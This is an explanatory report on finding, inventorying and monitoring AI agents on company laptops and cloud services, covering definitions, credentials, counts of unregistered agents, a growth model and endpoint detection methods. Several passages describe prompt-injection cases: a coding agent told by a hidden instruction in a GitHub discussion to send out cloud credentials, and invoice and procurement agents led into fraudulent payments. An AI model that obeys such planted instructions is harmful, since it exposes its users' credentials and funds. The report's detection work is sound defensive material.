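# Visibility into AI agents across cloud services and endpoints: finding them, mapping their access and stopping them

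## What agents are, where they run and whose access they use

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and tools carry them out. Organisations use agents to fix code, answer customers, process invoices and maintain servers. Large vendors supply some agents under contract. Employees install others on laptops or write them as short scripts, without telling anyone. Visibility means knowing which agents an organisation has, what they can reach and what they are doing. The usual tool for this is an inventory, a maintained list of each agent's owner, location, identity and access. An agent that runs in the organisation but is missing from the list is called an unregistered agent, or shadow agent. Discovery means finding these agents from the evidence they leave, without relying on anyone to report them.

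### What counts as an agent

To find agents, people need a definition they can apply to a real machine. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent as software with three properties. It reaches a language model, either through a provider's API (an interface for sending requests from one program to another) or on the same machine. It runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions. It also has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command shell, the file system, a browser or a network service. Both a commercial coding assistant and a home-made script of a few dozen lines can meet this definition.

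Without any one of these properties, an agent becomes something more familiar. Without the model, it is ordinary automation, like a nightly job that runs the same commands every time. Without the loop, it might be a program that sends each incoming email to a model and files the summary. Without the tools, it is a chatbot. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for the company's coding agent, states that without tools the model can only reply in text, and a person has to act on the reply.

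The same application can often be a chatbot for one employee and an agent for a colleague who has connected her mailbox to it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents, including the Claude and ChatGPT chat applications, which users can connect to their accounts elsewhere. A list of product names therefore can't show which employees are using agents.

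Other definitions include more properties. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six national cyber agencies, stresses autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and long-term planning. Microsoft's *What are agent identities* adds memory to the model, the loop and the tools. These definitions describe capable agents fairly, but they are not well suited to discovery, because nobody can detect a capacity for long-term planning by inspecting a laptop. A connection to a model service does leave a trace, as does a program that starts a shell. The three-property definition is broader and includes agents that request a person's approval before each command. Including them seems right, because people who face too many such requests start clicking "allow" by reflex, as the US standards institute NIST warns in its blog post *Back to the Future*.

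### A bug fix, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent on her laptop to fix the failing tests in a project. According to Anthropic, the agent would probably run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what the machines send each other during this kind of work, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex as the example.

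The agent program first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the current directory and finally the developer's request. This happens on the laptop, and the agent's own log is likely to be the fullest local record of it. Claude Code, for instance, writes each message, tool use and result to a plain-text file in the user's home directory.

Next, the program sends the prompt to the model in a web request. The company's network equipment can log the connection, but the traffic is encrypted and, as Canale and Soulis point out, you can't tell from the network which process on the laptop opened it. Software on the laptop can identify the process. Many companies already run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records activity on a device and can block that activity or isolate the device. The model provider receives the text of the prompt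 but may not keep a copy. OpenAI, for example, lets customers opt for zero data retention.

The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call. Here it requests a run of the test suite. The request itself changes nothing on the laptop. The agent program carries it out by starting a shell there, and EDR can record the new process, its parent and its command line. A later edit to a source file may leave only the changed file and a line in the transcript as evidence, because the agent program can write the file itself without starting a new process.

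The program appends the test output to the prompt and queries the model again. Codex resends the conversation each time, so the provider also receives whatever the agent has read from the developer's files. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the model writes its final message. If the developer also has the agent push its fix to a shared repository, the code-hosting service also has a record of the push, logged under whichever account the agent used.

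Many of an agent's tools are added through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP as a consistent way for agents to discover and use outside tools, data and services. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through this protocol. The specification allows a server to be a local process or a remote service (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A local server typically runs as a child process of the agent program, with the permissions of the user's account.

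Codex's sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command may touch, but according to Bolin it applies only to the shell tool that Codex supplies. MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. If the server is remote, the action takes place on someone else's computer, so the laptop's telemetry (the records that devices, applications and services produce about what happens on them) does not cover it. The Australian Signals Directorate lists this as one reason tool actions are hard to account for.

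### The places agents run

The parts of an agent can run in different places. In the bug fix, the loop ran on a laptop and the model ran at a provider. With a local runtime such as Ollama, the model also runs on the laptop, and no model traffic leaves the machine. For simplicity, this report treats an agent as running where its loop runs. By that definition, agents run in four main places, with different people in charge of each.

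| Place | Typical agents | Who administers it |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint (a device people work on, such as a laptop) | Claude Code, Codex, desktop assistants, home-made scripts | The IT department manages the device; the employee often installs and configures the agent |
| The organisation's own cloud account | Agents that engineers build and run on rented computing | The organisation's cloud or platform team, on machines the cloud company operates |
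| A business application with an agent builder | Agents in Salesforce Agentforce or Microsoft Copilot Studio | The application's administrator; the employee who builds the agent decides what it is for |
| A provider's cloud | GitHub's cloud coding agent; ChatGPT's agent mode, which drives a remote browser | The provider; the customer controls some settings and the access it has granted |

The provider's cloud is the hardest of these to observe from inside the organisation. Canale and Soulis exclude agents that run there from their endpoint detector, because an agent that edits files in GitHub's cloud leaves no trace on the laptop. The customer may also have little control there. When Michael and Roesner tried ChatGPT's agent mode in May and June 2026, they found no way to set permission policies for its remote browser.

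An agent product can run in more than one place, so knowing that staff use it is not enough to tell where it runs. Codex, for example, is available as a command-line program, a cloud service and a code editor extension. Users can also reach Claude Code from Slack.

Even products that offer a single view of agents have to combine data from separate sources. Okta's *AI agent discovery*, the documentation for one such product from an identity-management company, describes three sources. The product finds agents on laptops through CrowdStrike Falcon, an endpoint detection and response (EDR) product. It finds agents in a builder platform only after the customer connects that platform, and then collects details such as owner, status and permissions. For AI tools that employees connect to company accounts, a plug-in in managed browsers records the application's name, the user and the permissions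 that user approved. The plug-in presumably misses connections made in unmanaged browsers.

### Whose access an agent uses

An agent usually needs a credential to act on anything beyond the machine it runs on. A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity. This proof can be weak. Anyone who holds an API key can use it, as NIST notes, and the key doesn't identify the holder.

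The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it work inside the user's own session. A coding agent that a developer starts from her terminal runs under her account, and Anthropic says that Claude Code can run any command she could. It can also reach her saved logins. NIST objects that such an agent can impersonate the user with far more access than its task needs, which makes it harder to prove later who did what. The NIST post also describes people giving agents their personal and company passwords, which it calls a common pattern.

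An OAuth grant gives an AI tool part of a user's access. OAuth is a standard for issuing tokens to applications, and a grant is a recorded permission that lets one application use another on a user's or organisation's behalf. For example, a user signs in to Salesforce and approves a list of permissions, called scopes. The AI tool then holds a token and never needs the user's password. How much protection this gives depends on the scopes. Okta gives the example of a user who grants a third-party AI tool full access to the company's Salesforce data. Some grants don't involve a user. Microsoft distinguishes delegated permissions, which a user consents to, from application permissions, which an administrator gives to the application itself.

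Engineers often run unattended agents under a service account, which is an account used by software and not belonging to any individual person. Scheduled jobs have used these accounts for decades. Actions become hard to trace when several programs, or programs and people, share one. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) describes a hypothetical invoice agent that uses a shared technical account. The agent follows malicious instructions planted in its input, alters supplier records and sends fraudulent payments. Afterwards, investigators cannot tell from the account name whether a person, an ordinary program or an agent made the changes.

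The remaining option is to give the agent its own identity. Microsoft's identity service, Entra, now does this automatically for some agents. When an employee builds one in Copilot Studio, Entra creates an identity for it, records the employee as its sponsor and logs its sign-ins as those of an AI agent. The identity shows which agent is acting but doesn't determine whose permissions it uses. Microsoft lets an agent sign in as itself, with its own permissions, or exchange a user's token to act on that user's behalf. The Coalition for Secure AI wants tokens for acting on a user's behalf to name both the agent and the user, so that the delegation stays visible.

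NIST and the Coalition both favour separate identities for agents, as do the companies that sell them. Separate identities make sense for registered agents, but they help little with a script on a laptop that calls a model with a copied key, because nobody asked a directory to issue that script an identity. An empty list of agent identities is therefore weak evidence that there are no agents. Official guidance is also some way off. In November 2026, the NCCoE was still soliciting comments on the page for *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the US government's project on the subject.

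A single agent can combine several of these arrangements. The bug-fixing agent ran under the developer's account, might well have called the model with an API key, and could have updated a ticket through an MCP server that held an OAuth grant. Its effective access, meaning everything it can reach in practice, is wider than the permissions of any one identity, and no single console displays it.

### Existence, reach and activity

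Visibility means knowing which agents exist, what they can reach and what they are doing. The Coalition for Secure AI has nearly the same requirement: organisations must be able to reconstruct which agents existed, what they were allowed to do and what they did. Sellers sometimes define visibility differently. Okta asks where the agents are, what they can connect to and what they can do. A customer could answer all three questions without having any record of what the agents did.

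An organization can easily have one of these answers without the others. A software inventory may list Claude Code on 400 laptops but omit the tokens in the configuration files beside it. A Salesforce administrator may find a grant with full access to customer records. The grant shows what the token can reach in Salesforce, but not whether an agent or an ordinary application holds it, or whether anyone has used it recently. An audit log may show which account deleted a record, but if an agent was working in its user's session, the entry looks the same as if the user had deleted the record herself. That agent may not appear in any inventory either.

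Counting agents is also not simple. Microsoft observes that an agent may last only minutes, or that an automated workflow may create and destroy agents thousands of times a day. Some agents also start sub-agents. A figure for "agents" may therefore count products, installations, configured agents or running instances, and these can differ enormously for the same company. Because lists go out of date, the Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to check their registry periodically against the agents actually running and correct any differences.

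An agent's activity is also a poor guide to what it can access. The same guidance describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, whose owners reviewed its permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's permissions and begins approving payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. Before the attack, they could have shown only routine purchasing, so anyone who judged the agent's access by them would have greatly underestimated it.

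## How many agents go unrecorded and why they accumulate

Employees were running software without their IT departments' knowledge long before AI agents existed. Researchers call this shadow IT, which Silic and Back (2014) defined as any hardware, software or other solution that staff use without formal approval from IT. Canale and Soulis, in reviewing its history, attribute it to business units wanting tools faster than a central department can supply them, and to cloud services making tools easy to acquire. The employees involved rarely mean harm. Klotz and colleagues (2019) reviewed 107 studies of shadow IT and concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate its extent.

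Generative AI quickly repeated the pattern. In a 2025 global study of 48,000 people by Gillespie and colleagues, 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% said they had avoided revealing their use. The typical tool then was a chatbot in a browser, where network controls could detect it. Agents on laptops are harder to detect, and they can write and install more software themselves.

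### Counts from company devices

In a September 2026 keynote, CrowdStrike president Michael Sentonas described a Fortune 500 customer that had turned on CrowdStrike's agent discovery in August. The customer had approved 300 agents, but the software found 18,000 active on its endpoints. Columbus (2026), in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running*, reports that these included Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Kiro. CrowdStrike would not say how many of the remaining 17,700 were shadow AI.

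That refusal matters because subtracting 300 from 18,000 makes sense only if both numbers count the same thing, and they may not. CrowdStrike (2026) explains that administrators using its product permit or forbid *types* of agent, while discovery reports where agents are running and who is using them. If a company permits Claude Code and 6,000 developers install it, the list of approved types has one entry and discovery finds 6,000 installations, all permitted. Three hundred would be a very long list of types, so this customer was probably counting something else, perhaps individual agents that had passed a review. It is also unclear how many of the 18,000 were running. Columbus calls them active, but according to CrowdStrike's (2026) launch announcement, the product's inventory covers dormant agents too.

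CrowdStrike's consultants report similar cases with smaller numbers. One customer had 150 agents in its inventory, and CrowdStrike found over 500. If both counts used the same unit, at least 350 of that customer's agents were unregistered. This case is more informative than the 18,000 because it compares a search with an inventory. Another customer had not approved any agentic development, and the consultants found more than 70 active agents. Those agents were not necessarily unrecorded, since a company can list an agent that it never approved, or approve one and forget to list it.

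CrowdStrike adds that its consultants have yet to meet an organisation with an accurate inventory. That is believable, but they only meet organisations that hired someone to look, and CrowdStrike chose which ones to describe.

### One laptop, several totals

In March, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that its sensors had detected more than 1,800 distinct AI applications on customers' devices and nearly 160 million instances of them, an average of almost 90,000 instances per application.

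Individual developers also often use several AI tools. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports that 43% of developers ran two or more AI coding environments and 50.8% had at least one MCP server installed. Snyk sells software security tools, and its sample doesn't represent office staff in general, but it shows that the number of developers would be quite different from the number of tools they use.

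Installations are a third possible unit, but they are not straightforward to count. According to *Microsoft Intune Adds Local AI Agent Inventory for Better AI Visibility*, a blog post for administrators, Microsoft's device-management service distinguishes an agent installed for one user from one installed for everybody on the machine. Microsoft Defender also links each agent it discovers to devices and identities, so a customer could count every combination of user, device and tool. Counting processes inflates the total further. Canale and Soulis point out that a running agent is often a tree of processes, with the agent program at the top and its MCP servers, shells and browsers below.

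A company might have 100 developers who share 50 workstations in pairs, with Claude Code and Codex each installed once per machine for both users.

| What someone counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Products | 2 |
| Installations | 100 |
| Combinations of user, device and tool | 200 |
| Processes, if everyone runs both agents and each agent has one MCP server and one shell open | 600 |

Any of these could appear in a headline as the number of agents, and which one to use depends on the purpose. Someone removing software needs the number of installations, while someone working out whose access is at risk needs the number of combinations, because each user has different permissions.

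Differences of this kind probably explain why published estimates for large companies are so far apart. The research firm Gartner (2026) estimates that the average global Fortune 500 enterprise had fewer than 15 agents in 2025 and predicts that it will have more than 150,000 by 2028. Growth might explain part of the gap between 15 and the 18,000 agents at CrowdStrike's customer. But a single engineering team could run more than 15 coding agents, so Gartner is very unlikely to have counted the agents on developers' laptops. CrowdStrike has also told investors that there are roughly 90 agents per employee. Columbus notes that CrowdStrike attributes this ratio to outside research it doesn't identify. At that ratio, a company with 18,000 agents would have 200 employees, far fewer than any Fortune 500 company.

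People who estimate how many agents their own organisations have face the same difficulty. In the survey behind the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprises Are in Time to Trust Phase*, 58% of organisations estimated that they had between 1 and 100 agents. The Alliance, an industry body for cloud security, took the answers as a sign of confusion over what counts as an autonomous agent.

### Unapproved does not mean harmful

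An agent may lack approval because an employee ignored a policy or because the company has no approval process. A supplier may also add agent features to a business application in a routine update. The company has then approved the application but not the agent inside it, even though no employee did anything wrong. CrowdStrike lists such updates among the causes of the gap between inventories and the agents actually in use.

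Approving an agent doesn't guarantee that it is safe either. At the September conference, CrowdStrike demonstrated an attack on an engineer's Claude Code agent, which followed a link to a GitHub discussion. The discussion contained a hidden instruction to send out the engineer's cloud credentials, and CrowdStrike's sensor blocked the attempt. The attack would have worked the same way whether or not the employer had approved Claude Code.

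The evidence linking unapproved AI to losses is weak. Canale and Soulis cite IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, in which one breached organisation in five reported a breach involving shadow AI. IBM studied organisations that had already been breached, so the figure doesn't measure how often unapproved tools lead to breaches. CrowdStrike says that agents now trigger 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters as people do. But a lead is only a reason to investigate, and a coding agent that runs shell commands all day will presumably trigger many of them in its normal work.

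An unapproved agent usually hasn't been reviewed. Nobody has compared its permissions with its task or given it an owner, and the company may have no contract with the provider that receives its data. The number of unapproved agents is therefore a better measure of unexamined access than of threats.

### What survey respondents say

The most widely repeated survey result on this subject comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (20 April 2026). In it, 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their visibility into agents, yet 82% had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year. For 41% it had happened more than once. Respondents most often found these agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plug-ins (47%).

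The Alliance surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells agent discovery, paid for the project and helped write the questionnaire, while the Alliance's analysts interpreted the data. The sponsorship is a reason to look closely at how Token Security and the Alliance present the answers, though it doesn't make the answers false.

The survey doesn't support the headline of the Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). The 82% are respondents who reported having discovered previously unknown agents, and those agents are no longer unknown. The 18% who had discovered none may have had none, or may never have looked. The share of organisations with unknown agents today could therefore be above or below 82%.

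The contrast between 68% and 82% is also weaker than it seems. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) interprets the two figures together as misplaced confidence. Simko's *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (2026), written for Token Security, describes a "confidence gap" and offers the company's product as the remedy. If everyone answered both questions, at least half of the respondents must have given both answers, since the percentages add up to 150. But a security team could sensibly give both if it had recently bought a discovery tool, because it would have found agents it didn't know about and would now have good reason to feel confident. To show that respondents' confidence is misplaced, the Alliance would need to find agents that the confident ones were still missing, which a questionnaire cannot do.

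The question also covered autonomous workflows, so the 82% may include respondents who were thinking of ordinary automation. A sample of 418 would be large enough if the Alliance had drawn it at random, since chance would usually move the 82% by less than four points. The larger uncertainty is whether people who had recently been surprised by an agent were more likely to take part.

### What the numbers can support

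Telemetry doesn't depend on anyone's memory or candour, but it detects only what the software recognises on the devices where it runs. Microsoft's *Local agent discovery overview*, for example, describes finding *supported* agents on *onboarded* devices, so a home-made script or a contractor's own laptop could easily be missed. Such gaps lower the count, while dormant installations and duplicates raise it. Without knowing the size of either error, it is impossible to tell whether 18,000 was too high or too low. Surveys can cover things that no sensor records, such as whether the security team already knew about an agent, but respondents can't report the agents they don't know about, which are the ones at issue here.

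A vendor's headline can also rest on a comparison that has little to do with visibility. Snyk's *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026) claims that most security programmes see about a third of their organisation's AI. Snyk scanned some 1.39 million code repositories belonging to its customers and counted the AI components in them, including models, agent frameworks, MCP servers and datasets. The total was about three times the number of models, and Snyk assumed that a typical security team lists only its models. Snyk did not compare the total with any team's actual list, so the result only describes what AI software consists of. Canale and Soulis cite the claim as evidence that most unapproved artifacts go unfound, but Snyk's data do not show this.

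The same scan gives a limited measure of adoption. Of 3,044 customer accounts, 1,004 (33%) had an agent framework, an MCP server or both in their code, according to Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026). The share was 28.4% in an earlier edition based on just over 500 environments, but some of the rise could come from the change in sample.

Together, these sources make a good case that searches commonly find agents missing from the list, but they do not give a reliable figure for how many. A reliable figure would require searching a random sample of organisations, counting in one unit, and using a method with a known miss rate.

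### Why the stock grows

Even a complete list of a company's agents would soon be out of date. Canale and Soulis argue that agents speed up shadow IT in three ways. They make it very easy for an employee to build a tool instead of acquiring one. They act with the user's privileges, so they can install packages or schedule scripts without asking IT. They also leave behind what Canale and Soulis call artifacts, which are themselves unapproved. An artifact might be a script, an MCP server or another agent, which may then create artifacts of its own.

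There is reasonable evidence that agents are cheap to create. Canale and Soulis cite press coverage of a 2026 McKinsey survey in which almost a third of respondents said their employer had decided against a software purchase because coding agents could build an equivalent in-house.

Their growth model combines the three mechanisms. It begins with classic shadow IT, where employees acquire tools at a steady rate and the company retires a fixed share of them each month. The number of tools rises until retirements match acquisitions. If each employee acquires one tool every 20 months and the company retires 5% of the tools each month, the number levels off at one per employee.

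With agents, the stock of unapproved artifacts X in one month determines the stock in the next:

X(t+1) = (1 − d + s·f)·X(t) + r·A(t)

Here A is the number of employees using unapproved agents, and r is the number of artifacts each of them creates a month. The company retires a share d of the stock each month, including artifacts that people abandon. A fraction f of the artifacts is agentic, and each of those creates s new ones a month without a person's involvement. Each month the stock X therefore loses d·X artifacts and gains s·f·X from agentic artifacts and r·A from employees.

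If d is larger than s·f, the stock levels off at r·A/(d − s·f). If d is smaller, the stock grows without limit, and faster as it gets larger.

Canale and Soulis use r = 0.5, so each user creates an artifact every two months, and s·f = 0.10, which would hold if, for example, a tenth of artifacts were agentic and each made one more a month. With d = 0.05, the multiplier on the existing stock is 1.05, so the stock eventually grows by 5% a month and doubles about every 14 months. With d = 0.15, the multiplier is 0.95 and the stock settles at 0.5/0.05, or 10 artifacts per employee. The table below shows both cases starting with no artifacts, assuming for simplicity that every employee uses agents from the first month. Canale and Soulis assume that adoption rises gradually, which would delay the growth in both columns.

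| Time elapsed | Artifacts per employee, d = 0.05 | Artifacts per employee, d = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| 2 years | 22.3 | 7.1 |
| 3 years | 47.9 | 8.4 |
| 5 years | 177 | 9.5 |

The two companies would look similar for the first year, so a manager watching the total could not easily tell which case her company was in. Tripling the retirement rate would still leave 10 artifacts per employee, ten times the classic level. Getting down to one per employee by retirement alone would mean retiring 60% of the stock every month.

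Canale and Soulis chose these illustrative values to show the different regimes, and they do not claim that any organisation is above the threshold. They know of no measurement of s. The nearest evidence they have is Stein's 2026 analysis of about 177,000 agent tools, in which tools that change something in the world rose from 27% to 65% of usage. This shows that agents are acting more, but it does not show artifacts producing other artifacts. Runaway growth depends entirely on s. If s is zero and d stays at 0.05, the stock levels off at 10 per employee. The prediction of exponential growth is therefore speculative, while a large but limited rise requires only that artifacts be easy to create.

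The equation is also linear, so past the threshold it predicts endless growth, whereas real employees run out of attention and of tasks worth automating. It applies one value of d to every artifact, but a company might promptly remove well-known products while never finding home-made scripts. Its average retirement rate would then look adequate even as the scripts multiplied.

### Detection and retirement

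Detection does not appear in the equation, so even a flawless search every night would not by itself slow the growth of the stock. Supplying approved alternatives lowers A, and a policy on automations can lower f. Restricting permissions and allowing only listed MCP servers lowers r and s.

A company can deliberately retire only the agents it has found, so without detection, d consists only of abandonment. In the model an abandoned agent leaves the stock, but in a real company its credentials may keep working after everyone has forgotten it. The Cloud Security Alliance calls the accumulation of such leftovers "retirement debt".

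After finding an agent, an organisation must still decide what to do with it. Fürstenau and colleagues (2021) followed 27 shadow systems after their organisations identified them. The organisations phased some out, replaced others, and kept the rest, managed by IT or a business unit. Each outcome requires someone with the authority to choose it and a procedure for carrying it out. In the Alliance's survey, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired the agents they no longer needed.

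## How agents are identified on laptops and workstations

A company can retire only the agents it recognises, and on a laptop an agent looks much like any other program. However, agents leave evidence that the software is present, that it ran in the past, or that it is running now. Canale and Soulis sorted this evidence into six layers while building Agent Detector, an open-source program that searches Windows machines for agents. The same layers exist on macOS and Linux, although Linux keeps a poorer record of which programs have run.

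### Six layers of evidence

Software identity is anything that names the product: a program's file name, its folder, the product and company names in its file properties, and its publisher's digital signature. Some of these are easy to fake. Anyone can rename a file or sign it with a self-made certificate that bears a vendor's name. Agent Detector therefore ignores signatures that Windows can't verify. A name on its own shows that the product is present, and a name that belongs to a running process shows that the product is also active.

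Runtime structure exists only while a program runs. It covers the program's command line, the process that started it, the processes it has started, the libraries it has loaded and its environment variables, which are settings the program receives when it starts.

Network connections also show current activity. Windows keeps a table of open connections and the process that owns each one. It also lists programs waiting for connections, so a scan can find a local model runtime such as Ollama by the port it uses.

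Installation records show whether an agent is installed, but not whether anyone uses it. They include lists of installed programs, background services, editor and browser extensions, and packages that a developer has installed account-wide with npm or pip, the package managers for JavaScript and Python. These records are often the best evidence of agents that work inside a code editor, because the running process belongs to the editor. For example, VS Code runs its extensions in a Node.js process whose name doesn't reveal whether any of them is an agent.

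Configuration shows how someone has set an agent up. Claude Code and Codex both keep definitions of MCP servers in files in the user's home directory, so a scan can find the servers even when the agent is idle. Many agents also read settings from inside a project folder. Agent Detector doesn't search those folders, so it misses any MCP server that a developer has configured for a single project. Settings folders can also remain after a product is removed, or be used by a second product. With an earlier version of its catalog, Agent Detector reported leftovers of GitHub's command-line Copilot agent on a machine that didn't have it, because the Copilot built into VS Code had started using the same folder.

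The last layer, history, shows past use. Windows records which programs have run in the Background Activity Moderator's registry entries and in Prefetch files. Reading either one required administrator rights on the machine Canale and Soulis tested. Some agents also keep their own history in a folder. Agent Detector checks only the folder's last-modified time and does not open the conversations inside.

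### A commercial agent and a short script

Canale and Soulis compared the traces that two programs left on the same workstation. One was Claude Code, which was already installed. The other was a short Python script that imitated a home-made agent by keeping a connection open to Anthropic's API and sending harmless commands to a shell. The script used an invalid key, so it never received a model response, but an observer outside the process would still see the connection and shell that a simple working agent would have.

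| Layer | What it mainly shows | Claude Code | Python script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software identity | Presence | `claude.exe`, recognised by its install folder | Nothing beyond `python.exe` |
| Runtime structure | Current activity | Had started Command Prompt and PowerShell | Had started Command Prompt |
| Network connections | Current activity | Connected to Anthropic's API | Connected to Anthropic's API |
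| Installation records | Presence | Two versions of an editor extension, an npm package and a launcher script | Nothing |
| Configuration | Presence and set-up | Settings and data folders | Nothing |
| History | Past use | A recently changed project-history folder | Nothing specific to the script |

If Claude Code had been closed, three or four layers would still have shown that it was there. But when the script stops, its connection and shell disappear. An administrator may find a record that Python ran, but any other Python program would leave the same record.

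This is why software inventories miss home-made agents. EDR and vulnerability-management products commonly build an inventory of each device from registry entries and files on disk, and refresh it every few hours. Those sources cover the identity and installation layers, where the script has nothing of its own. The inventory will list Python, but it will also do so for many developers who have never written an agent. Refreshing it more often wouldn't help. Installed commercial agents do appear in the inventory, but they are listed whether or not anyone opens them.

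Many agents fall between these two. A script that uses an agent framework, such as CrewAI or LangChain, may leave the framework's package in the installation records. That record is a useful lead, but it shows only that someone could have built an agent on the machine.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

The script did open an encrypted outgoing connection and start a shell. A simple rule could flag any interpreter (a program such as Python or Node.js that runs scripts) that does both. EDR products have long caught unknown malware in a similar way, for instance by detecting that a document editor has started a shell.

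Ordinary development work also fits the rule. `npm install` downloads packages over an encrypted connection and runs their installation scripts in a shell. An administrator's PowerShell script may call a Microsoft web service and then run commands.

Canale and Soulis make the objection precise by describing a running program p as a pair:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β(p) is the program's behaviour, including the shape of its process tree, its file activity, and the number, timing and volume of its connections. Its identity, ι(p), is any text that identifies a particular product or service, such as the name of a publisher, package or remote host. Generic component names like `python.exe` count as behaviour because they show what kind of program is running, not which product it is.

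Two programs are behavioural twins if their observed behaviour is the same but their identities differ. A detector that reads only behaviour must classify both the same way. If one is an agent and the other is not, the detector will either miss the agent or raise a false alarm about its twin.

It is easy to make such a pair by replacing the address of Anthropic's API in the Python script with that of PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The edited script still polls a web service and sends commands to a shell, on the same schedule, but it is now ordinary automation.

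Canale and Soulis admit that the statement is trivial. How much it matters in practice depends on how similar real programs look to the detector, which depends on how much of their behaviour it examines. If it examines only the process tree and whether there is a connection, many programs on a developer's laptop will look nearly identical.

There may be far fewer twins when behaviour is compared in more detail. A model typically sends its answer as a stream of small pieces, and an agent may run its next command as soon as the answer ends. The timing of a package download is different. These features count as behaviour under the definition above, so exact twins would share them, but real agents and real automation often wouldn't. Canale and Soulis tested only simple structural rules, and they accept that a detector built on timing and volume might separate agents from automation.

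There is some evidence that agents can be identified from their encrypted traffic. Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified which agent had produced the traffic with an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. But their method needs equipment on the network path and a trained model, and it doesn't identify the process or the user. Software on the laptop can usually read the name of the remote service directly, which is cheaper and easier to explain to the person whose program it flags.

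Security software normally looks for malicious behaviour, but an agent is mostly doing what its user asked, with that user's rights. The company needs to know whether it has approved the tool, which even a perfect behavioural detector could not show. To find out, the company has to identify the tool.

Identity is not enough either, because a chat application and an agent may both connect to Anthropic, and the connection doesn't show which one can run commands. Canale and Soulis therefore look for identity and behaviour together.

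### How the correlation works

Agent Detector starts with a snapshot of the machine's processes, connections, installed software, settings and execution history. It compares the snapshot with a catalog of 39 tools and 184 entries for model providers and other AI services.

It tries to match each running process to a known tool by file name, install folder, command line, package or signature. `claude.exe` matches, but the Python script doesn't, so the script is not yet identified as an agent.

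Next, Agent Detector works out which processes are talking to a model. The connection table gives only the numerical address of the other end, so Agent Detector looks for the service's name in the DNS cache, where Windows briefly keeps recently looked-up names and their addresses. It can also match the address to a published range. Anthropic reserves a range for its API, so a connection to it identifies the service even after the name has left the cache. Many other providers use a content-delivery network, whose addresses they share with unrelated websites, so a match there is weaker evidence. Agent Detector skips browsers and leaves web use of AI to the company's web proxy.

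Some agents reach their model by another route. Most let the user redirect them with an environment variable such as `OPENAI_BASE_URL`. If the variable points to a host outside the catalog, Agent Detector reports a possible relay, which is a server that passes requests on to a model provider under its own name. Agent Detector also looks for programs connected to the ports that local model runtimes use.

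It checks behaviour only after linking a process to a model. It then looks for a shell or an interpreter among the processes one or two levels below that process, and if it finds one, it reports a probable agent. The script that calls PyPI behaves like an agent, but it never reaches this step because nothing has linked it to a model.

The test for a probable agent is narrower than the three-property definition of an agent. An agent that edits files or makes web requests within its own process doesn't start a shell, so it fails the test. Agent Detector may still report it as a program that uses a model, or recognise it as a known product.

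Agent Detector recognises MCP servers by the usual forms of their command lines and attaches each one to the nearest ancestor process that communicates with a model. A server that Claude Code started therefore appears in Claude Code's entry, while a server with no such ancestor gets its own entry.

Finally, Agent Detector adds the evidence from installation records, configuration and history, and produces one finding for each combination of tool and user. Each finding has an activity level and a confidence level.

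| Level of activity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Active | Running or connected now |
| Recent | Ran within the last 30 days |
| Installed | Present, with no sign of recent use |
| Residue | Leftover data from a removed tool |

Confidence is high if the finding is based on a package identity, an install folder, a command line or a verified signature. It is medium for a file name, a behaviour or a configuration, and low for circumstantial evidence such as a connection to a shared address. Claude Code was identified as active with high confidence, and the Python script as active with medium confidence.

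Agent Detector takes the highest level of activity and the highest confidence separately from all the evidence in a finding, so "active, high confidence" could combine proof that a product is installed with weaker evidence that it is running. Analysts can check this in the evidence included with each finding. "Active" also doesn't mean that a person is using the tool, because Claude Desktop and the Codex application both install Windows services that run whether or not anyone opens them.

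### Periodic scans and continuous recording

Agent Detector runs two minutes after a user logs on and then every hour. If a scan comes at a random moment in the hour, it has a 1 in 720 chance of coinciding with a script that runs for five seconds, and a 1 in 6 chance for a script that runs for ten minutes. If the ten-minute script runs once a day at random times, the chance that at least one scan coincides with it over 20 working days rises to about 97%.

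These are best cases, because they assume the script stays visible for as long as it runs. A real agent may open and close its connection many times, and the provider's name may expire from the DNS cache while the connection is still open. Hourly scans will also never catch a scheduled job that always starts a few minutes after one scan and finishes before the next.

The alternative is to record events as they happen. Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool for Windows, can record every new process, network connection and DNS lookup, along with the process responsible. A company could search the log for a process that looked up a model provider's domain name and later started a shell. This works on the same principle as Agent Detector, but it would also catch the five-second script and doesn't depend on the DNS cache. Canale and Soulis proposed this search but didn't test it.

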